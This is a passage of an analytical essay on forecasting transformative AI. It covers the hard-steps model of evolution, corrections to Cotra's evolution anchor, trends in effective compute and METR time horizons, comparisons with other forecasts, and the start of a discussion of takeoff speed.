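His model divides the path to intelligence into steps that must happen in order. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable or, as Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, describes it, one that is against the odds in the available time. Each hard step has the same small chance of happening every year once the previous one is complete. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is then roughly

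T^n / (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

where β₁ to βₙ are the expected waiting times. For two steps that usually take 100 billion years each, a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has a chance of 5² / (2 × 100 × 100), or one in 800. Doubling the time to 10 billion years makes success four times as likely. With six steps, it would make success 64 times as likely.

The model also predicts the timing of the steps on a successful planet. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) compares the steps to locks that a person picks by trial and error. Each person has one hour to pick five locks, which usually take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and only the successes are reported. In successful attempts, the easiest locks take about their usual time, while the hard ones all take a similar fraction of an hour. Even a lock that usually took a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average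 in a successful attempt. We can therefore use the times to estimate how many hard locks there were, but not how hard each one was.

The habitable time left after the last hard step is on average about as long as the gap between two hard steps. So a forecaster can estimate the number of hard steps by dividing the time already used by the time remaining. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues date Earth's first oceans to between 4.4 and 4.2 billion years ago and expect complex life to become impossible in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years, which gives between three and six steps. When Carter proposed the model, scientists thought the biosphere had another 4 billion years, which implied only one or two.

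By the same reasoning, the evidence allows for a few extremely unlikely steps in the evolution of intelligence, but not hundreds. Intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If it requires n such hard steps, the chance that it appears that early on a planet where it evolves in time is 0.8^n, which is 21 percent for seven steps, 7 percent for twelve and about one in five billion for a hundred.

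### The dispute over the timing

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose four transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each one usually takes, whereas the usual calculation estimates the number of steps. In one version, life began 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago and human intelligence close to the present. They assumed no prior knowledge of the order of magnitude of each waiting time, within wide limits, and corrected for the fact that observers see only histories in which intelligence evolved.

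| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

These figures imply an 89 percent probability that the chance is lower than one in 10^24, in which case humans are probably alone in the observable universe.

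The dates provide good evidence against short waiting times. If a step usually took a million years, it would be very surprising for it to take a billion on Earth. But observers would see much the same history whether the waiting time was a trillion years or a billion billion, so the dates can't be used to tell these apart. The extreme results therefore depend on the longest waiting time that the calculation allows, 10^19 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. They reply that a sceptic would need a very low limit to reach the opposite conclusion. With four transitions, the limit would have to be about 16 billion years to give even a 10 percent probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. This supports their claim that intelligence is not easy to evolve, but a forecaster shouldn't treat 10^24 as a measurement.

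Their model also makes a testable prediction. Small, dim stars called red dwarfs last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. With four hard steps, the extra time would make success 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times as likely. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, nearly all civilisations would orbit red dwarfs, so it would be strange that humans don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less habitable. Evidence that these planets suit complex life would count heavily against the model.

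Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They argue that Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of the intermediate stages, such as cells with nuclei and multicellular animals, and that each stage evolved fairly quickly once changes in the environment made it possible. In the paper's preprint, they wrote that humans evolved "on time", rather than early or late.

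They also argue that an innovation can be unique without having been improbable. For example, the first species to acquire it may fill the ecological role so completely that no other species evolves the innovation later. The claim is cautious. Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* quotes Mills as saying only that hard steps "may not actually exist".

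Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a simple version of this idea. They assumed that land vertebrates were impossible until oxygen reached modern levels about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence was impossible until land vertebrates appeared about 340 million years ago. The later starting dates made short waiting times more plausible. Even so, more than 60 percent of the probability stayed on rates at which intelligence has less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving. They also objected that environmental explanations need a separate reason for each long delay, whereas rare chance events explain all of them.

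The test shows that late oxygen doesn't rule out hard steps, but it provides no evidence for them, because the 60 percent again depends on the prior probability of very long waiting times. Biologists could make more progress by finding an easy route to cells with nuclei, or a second independent origin of life. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, which is why few people now consider it a hard step.

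The two explanations fit the same dates but have different consequences for a forecaster. If Mills and colleagues are right, 10^41 FLOP needs little or no correction for luck. It may even be too high, because it would include the computation animals used while environmental conditions such as low oxygen delayed evolution, and engineers would not face that delay.

### What octopuses and crows add

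The dates leave open how hard each step was, but other intelligent animals help narrow it down. An observer's own ancestors must have evolved every ability that intelligence requires, however improbable. This selection effect does not apply to distantly related animals. If they independently evolved the same abilities, which biologists call convergent evolution, those abilities were probably not very hard to evolve from the animals' common ancestor.

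Moravec's example was the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. The ancestors of crows separated from those of humans about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem roughly as intelligent as non-human great apes.

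So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's. But these animals share a common ancestor, and some of what they inherited from it could have taken luck to evolve. The ancestor already had a nervous system of this kind, which may have evolved only once. It may also have had some less obvious feature that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes. Octopuses, flies and people have very different eyes, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which they inherited from a common ancestor.

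Convergent evolution provides the least evidence about the last step to humans, since no other species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this absence is only weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans became the dominant tool-users and drove other species extinct, including their closest relatives, so most civilisations might see no other species as intelligent as themselves even if intelligence evolves easily. It is also possible that the brains of crows and octopuses work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards a general reasoner.

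Biologists and linguists disagree about whether language was such a step. Some think natural selection improved it gradually, as it did the eye, while others think it appeared suddenly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the possibility that language needed a particular combination of genetic variants, none of which was useful on its own. Selection could not have built such a combination piece by piece, so it could have taken an extremely long time to arise.

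### The size of the correction

In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil asked whether luck on this scale makes the evolutionary estimate worthless. The most direct correction is to divide the estimate by the chance of success. He took that chance from Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which spread through space and visibly change it. If such civilisations start about a billion light years apart, roughly one arises per 10^20 planets. Simulating that many planets in parallel would take 10^41 × 10^20 = 10^61 FLOP.

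But engineers don't have to start again each time. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, John Schulman pointed out to Erdil that many short independent attempts are much less useful than one long attempt. A simulation that keeps running can build on the steps it has completed, while a planet that completes four of six steps loses that progress when its star destroys it. With n steps, the chance of success grows as T^n, where T is the running time, so making success 10^20 times as likely requires running the simulation only (10^20)^(1/n) times as long.

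| Number of hard steps | Extra computation for one long attempt | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 3 | About 5 million times | 5×10^47 |
| 6 | About 2,000 times | 2×10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

Erdil used about ten steps, which gives a correction factor of only 100. Ahuja and Schmidt cite six steps from Hanson's model, with a plausible range of three to twelve, and report Erdil's conclusion as a correction of at most six orders of magnitude. That would put the requirement between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. Three steps give a correction of 6.7 orders of magnitude, so the limit of six is close to the pessimistic end of Hanson's range.

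The time needed could exceed this limit, however, because the formula assumes that every step stays hard throughout the longer run. That is roughly right if the steps are about equally hard. But suppose that five of the six usually take ten times as long as the planet stays habitable, and the other takes 10^12 times as long. The chance of completing all six in time is again about one in 10^20. Running the simulation 2,000 times as long would almost certainly complete the five easier steps, but the hardest would still have a chance of only about one in 500 million. Engineers would need to run it for something like 10^12 times as long. Nobody can rule this out from the dates because, as with Hanson's locks, the hard steps on a successful planet take similar times however unequal their difficulty.

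The 10^20 is also uncertain. As Erdil noted, an infinite universe would contain observers even if success were far rarer than that, so the number of failed planets has no upper limit. A correction of a few orders of magnitude is a reasonable estimate if the steps are similar in difficulty and Hanson's model is about right, but the true correction could be larger.

### Erdil's case for no correction

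Erdil also argued that the correction might be zero, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have appeared in roughly the last 10 million years. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, so the change from apes to humans was too quick to be one of them. In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil added that if this change had been a hard step, there would have to be about 100 such steps, which fits poorly with Earth's history.

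Two hard steps can occur much closer together than the average spacing. With six hard steps in 5.2 billion years, the chance that a particular gap is shorter than 10 million years is about 1 percent. That is substantial evidence against a hard step from apes to humans, but only if an ape was the necessary starting point. If evolution could have reached human intelligence from something like a monkey, a crow or an early mammal, the wait for that step began much earlier, and a hard step that ended with humans would fit the expected spacing. Shulman therefore allows for one hard step since the first primates, though probably not more.

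Catastrophes could also disturb the spacing of the hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the hard steps on successful planets bunch together towards the present. The growth in biological complexity over the past 500 million years could then include hard steps that biologists have overlooked. Erdil was unsure of his own argument, and these objections are good reasons not to set the correction to zero based on the dates alone.

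### Which steps matter for AI

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts computation from the first neurons onward, so it doesn't have to cover luck before that point. Three of the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied (the origin of life, cells with nuclei and sexual reproduction) were complete by then. AI developers have computers and don't need to repeat any of them, so a forecaster has no reason to raise the estimate to account for the improbability of life itself.

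Only hard steps in the last 600 million years matter, and the timing suggests there were few, perhaps one or none. If there was one, the correction depends on how hard that step was, and a single long attempt has no advantage over many short ones. If there were six equally hard steps and one in 10^20 planets succeeded, each step would usually take about 700 times as long as Earth stays habitable. Repeating just one of them would take about 6,000 times as long as neurons have existed, which adds nearly four orders of magnitude to the estimate. If the steps are unequal, the correction could be much smaller or much larger.

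A forecaster who starts from existing neural networks has even less to correct for, because developers have already passed some possible hard steps. Shulman suggested that if the hard steps came early in evolution, few would remain in the later stages leading to humans, so AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning before human-level AI. If language was a late hard step, language models got past it by training on human writing. Developers therefore no longer need to repeat whatever luck the evolution of language involved, though this doesn't show that language was easy to evolve, since the models learned from people who already had it.

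Animals have repeatedly evolved many of the abilities that AI systems still lack. Octopuses, crows and elephants can all handle unfamiliar objects and keep learning throughout their lives, so the difficulty of building a household robot probably doesn't mean that evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce the same skills. The main exception would be if all these animals inherited some property of the first neurons that artificial networks lack. Shulman and Bostrom thought this possible, because even good computer models of neurons might leave out something subtle but important. The progress of artificial networks since then makes it less likely that any such property is needed for most kinds of reasoning.

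## Turning a computation estimate into a date, and checking it

To turn an estimate such as 10^41 FLOP into a date, a forecaster has to weigh it against other estimates and then predict when somebody will be able to afford that much computation. Ajeya Cotra did both in 2020, and there are now six years of data to compare with her assumptions.

### Mixing the anchors

Cotra weighted each of her six anchors by her probability that its estimate is roughly the minimum compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Three of the anchors assume an ordinary neural network that takes about ten times as much computation to run as the brain. They differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how long it takes to get useful feedback.

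| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 30% | 3×10^34 |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| All six are too low | 10% | No transformative AI this century |

These are the weights in Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's guide to her report swaps the figures for the shortest and longest horizons.

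Cotra chose the weights by judgement, working down from the largest requirement. She could see a case for a 25 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but not for a 50 percent chance. She was about 80 percent confident that the long-horizon network, or something that needed less computation, would be enough, though she could understand someone putting that probability at a third.

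To sample from the mixture, the program picks an anchor with a probability equal to its weight, draws a requirement from that anchor's range, and repeats this many times. Adding up the weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least computation, gives a rough estimate of the median. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors total 35 percent, and the medium-horizon network brings the total to 65 percent, so the median falls in the middle of the medium-horizon range, near 3×10^34 FLOP.

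The evolution anchor is far above that point, so moving it from 10^41 to 10^61 would not change the median. It would only lower the chance of transformative AI this century, by at most 10 percentage points, which is the anchor's weight. The disputes over nematodes, simulated worlds and hard steps therefore have almost no effect on Cotra's headline date, though they matter a great deal to anyone who uses evolution as an upper bound.

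*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum discussion of a later review, discusses whether a mixture is the right way to combine the anchors. If two anchors were independent measurements of the same quantity, the usual statistical rule would merge them into one estimate between the two. Equally uncertain estimates of 10^31 and 10^41 would become 10^36, which neither anchor supports. But Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, and she expects one of them to be about right, so it makes sense to keep them separate. The discussion also covers taking the lowest or highest of several estimates. Cotra has already allowed for the lowest, because her weights refer to the smallest amount of computation that would be enough.

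### Growth in effective compute

Each year AI developers can spend more, buy more computation per dollar and get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines all three. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Cotra uses 2020 as the base year. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. Her requirements are in the same unit, so a requirement of 10^41 means 10^41 FLOP used as well as researchers could have used it in 2020.

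According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected a rapid rise in spending until 2025 and then the following rates:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years (1.41x a year), until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years (1.32x a year), and levels off after a total fall of six orders of magnitude.
- Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years (1.26x to 1.41x a year), up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

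Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 2.5x a year. The time needed to reach a requirement is

years = log10(required ÷ available) ÷ log10(growth per year)

The calculation for the evolution anchor starts from the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which is 18 orders of magnitude below the anchor's 10^41. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review of the forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the growth rate Cotra expected at 3.6x a year and the rate in Epoch AI's data at 10.7x.

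| Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date | Effect of a thousandfold error in the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 45 | 2065 | 7.5 years |
| 3.6x | 32 | 2052 | 5.4 years |
| 10.7x | 17.5 | 2037 | 2.9 years |

On these figures, even a correction of six orders of magnitude for evolutionary luck adds less than six years at the fastest rate.

Alexander gives two figures for the annual growth in Cotra's forecast, and I calculated one from her stated rates. Of these, 2.5x fits her forecast best. Alexander describes the whole gap to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 30 years to close at 2.5x a year. That leads to 2050, close to her median. At 3.6x, it would take less than 22 years. Alexander also uses 3.6x for the growth of raw computation in Epoch AI's data, so he may have carried the number over by mistake.

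The dates in the table assume constant growth, but the top rate can't last long. That rate, 10.7x a year, combines 3.6x more computation with 3.0x better algorithms. After 17.5 years, the largest run would use about 5×10^32 FLOP. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and it would buy about 10^19 after the price halved seven times. The run would then cost roughly $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Unless hardware prices fall much faster than she expected, 2037 is too early for the evolution anchor.

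Cotra's limits on spending and prices prevent results like this. One percent of American GDP in 2020 was about $200 billion, which would buy 2×10^34 FLOP once prices had fallen by the full six orders of magnitude, in about 2070. Reaching the evolution anchor would require nearly seven more orders of magnitude from better algorithms, which at her rates takes until between 2065 and 2087, so under these limits the anchor comes within reach only late in the century.

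With these limits, errors in the anchor also shift the date further, because gaining one order of magnitude takes seven to ten years once only algorithms are improving. Sarma and colleagues write that modest changes in the biological estimates can move such forecasts by decades. That is true of requirements beyond the reach of hardware growth, but not while all three trends continue.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast the price of computation will fall. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a tournament on existential risk, and attributes much of the difference in results to this disagreement. It also notes that Cotra considered her own price forecasts unreliable after 2040.

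Better algorithms also may not bring the evolution anchor any closer. A more efficient way to train language models doesn't reduce the computation needed to simulate a worm. In the forum discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one participant acknowledged that the evolution anchor's computation requirement might fall more slowly than those of the neural network anchors, though he thought it could also fall faster. He added that nobody would get close to the evolution anchor anyway. If none of the gains from better algorithms carried over and raw computation grew at 3.6x a year, closing the gap would take 32 years instead of 17.5.

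### The record since 2020

With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings, for which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2090 and 2040. The chance by 2036 was 2 percent with the conservative settings and 45 percent with the aggressive ones.

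In 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her own median to 2040, a date she had called aggressive two years earlier. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists her revised probabilities as 15 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050.

In 2023, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to the model. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Before AGI, AI systems can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms. This makes effective compute grow faster, so later systems can do more of the work.

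For example, ten orders of magnitude take about 25 years at 2.5x a year. If AI doubles the pace of progress over the last four, they take five years instead of ten. Including this feedback loop in Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate that going from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all would take about three years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the new inputs, especially how much research AI can automate, are as uncertain as the old ones and largely determine the result.

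In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer data. His *Takeoff speeds update* uses Epoch AI's figures, which imply that effective compute grows about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original. With these figures, the model predicts full economic automation around 2030. His central scenario is 2027–28, his aggressive one 2026 and his conservative one 2035. Crox attributes the new date mainly to the faster growth and to his use of estimates of how much research current AI systems can automate. The 2030 figure therefore reflects more than a correction to one number in Cotra's forecast.

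In his review, Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress, which she had warned was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image recognition. They measured how much computation successive models needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halvings every two to three years, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Alexander cites later research suggesting that she should have assumed faster progress than the 16-month figure, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which most of the gains had already been made, and progress on harder tasks is faster.

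We can calculate the effect of each correction for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, starting in 2020 and using Cotra's long-run rates.

| Assumption | Algorithms | Raw computation | Total per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 1.3x | 1.9x | 2.5x | 2051 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 1.7x | 1.9x | 3.1x | 2044 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 3.0x | 1.9x | 5.6x | 2036 |
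| Epoch AI's rate for computation only | 1.3x | 3.6x | 4.8x | 2038 |
| Epoch AI's rates for both | 3.0x | 3.6x | 10.7x | 2032 |

The largest single error is in algorithms, as Alexander argues, but in this calculation the error in raw computation is almost as large. The table is somewhat unfair to Cotra because it leaves out the faster growth in spending that she expected before 2025. Alexander says her estimates of spending and prices were close, but that she ignored the growing length of training runs.

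His review mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41. The difference is four orders of magnitude, or about four years at the 10.7x rate, and it doesn't affect his argument about algorithms.

### Task horizons and horizon lengths

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. This measurement seems relevant to Cotra's effective horizon length, which has a similar name.

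*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

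Cotra's horizons concern feedback during training, while METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do. Alexander compares the two directly and concludes that METR's results rule out the anchor based on seconds, since models can already do most tasks of that length and are still not AGI. But these models learned mostly by predicting the next word, so METR's results if anything support the short-horizon anchor, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of the models' ability comes from later training on longer tasks.

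METR's measure is more useful as a separate check on the date. Alexander reports that the forecasting group AI Futures guesses AI will seriously accelerate its own development once its horizon reaches a few weeks to a few months. A month of work is about 170 hours, which is between three and four doublings from 16 hours. The horizon would reach one month in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, as METR has found since 2024, or in early 2028 if it doubles about every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025. It would reach one year between late 2027 and 2030.

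These dates use no biology and no estimate of computation, but they rest on the assumption that succeeding half the time on well-defined tasks carries over to real projects, where someone has to decide what the task is and notice when it has gone wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is poor evidence of the amount the other needs. Similarly, an engineer who knew how many times a horse's muscles contract in a mile would learn almost nothing about how many times a car's engine must turn. As support, Yudkowsky cited earlier failed forecasts, including Moravec's.

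He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, mentions that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He reasoned partly that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then.

Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that the report did not make. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build it in one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually broaden. He uses Cotra's model to limit which probabilities are reasonable. He gave transformative AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060 and had trouble understanding estimates outside 25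 to 75 percent. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance by 2036 and had little sympathy for estimates above 50 percent.

This answers Yudkowsky's objection in one direction only. If 3×10^34 FLOP would be enough for a crude method, a better method needs less, so the estimate can still support a claim that AI is unlikely to take longer than a certain time, but not that it is unlikely to come sooner. Karnofsky needed other reasons for his ceiling of 50 percent for 2036, and some depended on the growth rates. He wrote that if long-horizon training turned out to be important, it was hard to imagine enough computation by then. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, it reaches the long-horizon anchor's 10^38 FLOP in about 2035. Errors in the growth rates can therefore still make the model wrong when it is read as a set of bounds.

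Alexander's review reopened the argument in 2026. He concluded that Cotra's approach had mostly worked and that one badly estimated input had spoiled the result. A reply on the forum LessWrong disputed this. It accepted that a chain of rough guesses can give a good answer when each guess is nearly right, since five independent guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically produce a combined error of less than a factor of five. But it argued that averaging several estimates helps only if the reasoning behind each one is sound, and it treated the evolution anchor as a sign that the reasoning was not. On this view, if nematodes account for most of the total, and what an individual worm's neurons did had no bearing on how humans evolved, the number is meaningless and its presence in the model should make readers doubt the other anchors too.

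That is a reasonable criticism of using the evolution anchor as a central estimate, but it is a weaker argument against the other anchors. Cotra derived the neural network anchors separately, from the size of the brain and the amount of data that existing models needed, so they don't depend on a count of worms, though they have other faults.

The LessWrong reply also argued that AI did go through the kind of change Yudkowsky had expected. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them compute for longer on each answer. The reply estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, compared with roughly a hundredfold increase between earlier generations. Alexander had noticed the same change and considered it too small to explain the forecast's error. One commenter on the reply agreed with him, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person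 to do the work. Cotra's model counts only training compute, so it can include this kind of improvement only as part of algorithmic progress.

### How much the anchors mattered

With the corrected growth rates, Cotra's requirements lead to a date in the early 2030s. Alexander takes this as a sign that most of her model was sound. But the date matches other current forecasts, not an observed event, and those forecasts could all be wrong together.

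The match would also have been easy to get without any biology. At 10.7x a year, effective compute reaches the short-horizon requirement in 2028, the medium-horizon one in 2031 and the long-horizon one in 2035. Any guess between 10^31 and 10^38, even an arbitrary one, would therefore have given a date within the same seven years. Alexander similarly observes that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. He suggests that the extreme anchors cancelled out, by design or by luck.

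The growth rate matters much more. If computation really grew 5.6x a year rather than 10.7x, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take over four years longer, the same delay as if the anchor were about 32,000 times too low. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that the complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she used single values for how fast prices and algorithms would improve, where she should have used ranges. With ranges, her model would have given more weight to early dates.

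Another weakness, which Alexander passes on from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422*, is the choice of base year. Cotra estimated how inefficient artificial designs are compared with the brain by using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet her model uses the result as a requirement for 2020 and lowers it every year from then on.

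A 20-year error in the base year changes the requirement by about two and a half orders of magnitude at Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, but by nine and a half at the corrected rate of 3.0x a year. The error doesn't affect every part of the model, because Cotra took the amount of training data and the ratio of computation to parameters from networks of her own time.

The record is good evidence for treating AI progress as growth in effective compute, but only weak evidence for the anchors. In 2020, when few people had any estimate of the compute required, the anchors were useful mainly because they suggested that a few decades of growth might be enough to reach it. The evolution anchor added least to this, because the brain-based anchors gave lower requirements and had most of the weight.

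### The 2030 result beside other forecasts

Crox's date of 2030 comes from running a model with one set of inputs. Most other forecasts made or still in use in 2026 give later dates, and they predict different things. Sarma and colleagues collected several of them in a report that language models drafted and researchers checked. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

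*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports later dates than Crox or Metaculus. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
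| *Takeoff speeds update*, 2025 | Full economic automation | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's criteria | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI by a demanding definition | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The survey question worded most like Crox's "full economic automation" is about full automation of labour, and its forecast date is 86 years later. Some of that gap comes from how people respond to the question, since the same researchers gave answers 69 years apart for two events that sound almost alike. Some of it is a real disagreement about whether employers, regulators and customers would adopt such systems as soon as they existed. Cotra's model leaves out adoption, and she thought it overstated the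 chance of very early dates because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays.

Comparing Cotra's anchors with actual AI progress will test them better than comparing them with other forecasts. If effective compute keeps growing at 10.7x a year, it will pass the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors by about 2031, and the long-horizon median by 2035. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, Cotra will have placed roughly 70 percent of the probability in her mixture on requirements that were too low.

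## Using human evolution to forecast the speed of AI progress

AI could take weeks or decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call the speed of this change the takeoff speed, and they cite the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evolutionary evidence about it. In a small fraction of the history of animals, one line of apes went from cracking nuts to landing on the Moon. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI could make a similar jump, while their opponents think the human jump had causes that AI development doesn't share.

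### What changed in the brain

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six to ten million years ago. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, in both volume and number of neurons.

| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | About 390 cm³ | About 1,350 cm³ | 3.5 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | About 28 billion | About 86 billion | 3.1 |
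| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 6 to 7 billion | About 16 billion | 2.5 |

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons in primate brains grows almost in proportion to brain size, and that the human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, would weigh about 35 kilograms. She therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. But the total number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

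The threefold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains is small by the standards of AI. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6x a year, so it triples in about a year. If brain size alone explained the difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans, and models responded to size as brains do, AI should already have made several jumps that large. GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3 (2.1×10^25 FLOP compared with 3.1×10^23) and was much better, but GPT-3 could already write passable English. Brain size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

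### Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference in intelligence between humans and *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to better algorithms in the brain. He argues that if a larger brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done it much faster, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. His argument about takeoff speed concerns the returns on such improvements, meaning how much ability each further unit of effort adds.

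If returns had diminished sharply, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Their typical brain volumes are 450, 850 and 1,350 cm³ respectively, so growth sped up from about 125 cm³ per million years in the first stage to about 280 in the second. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence from tools, campfires and throat anatomy looks similar, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

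He then asks what would happen if the mind being improved were also doing the improving. Natural selection worked on hominid brains at a pace that didn't depend on how clever the hominids were. An AI that does AI research could use each gain to reach the next one sooner. A simple equation illustrates the idea. Let X be all the effort spent so far on improving a mind, and let the mind's ability be X^p. If its ability sets the rate at which further effort accumulates, then

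dX/dt = X^p

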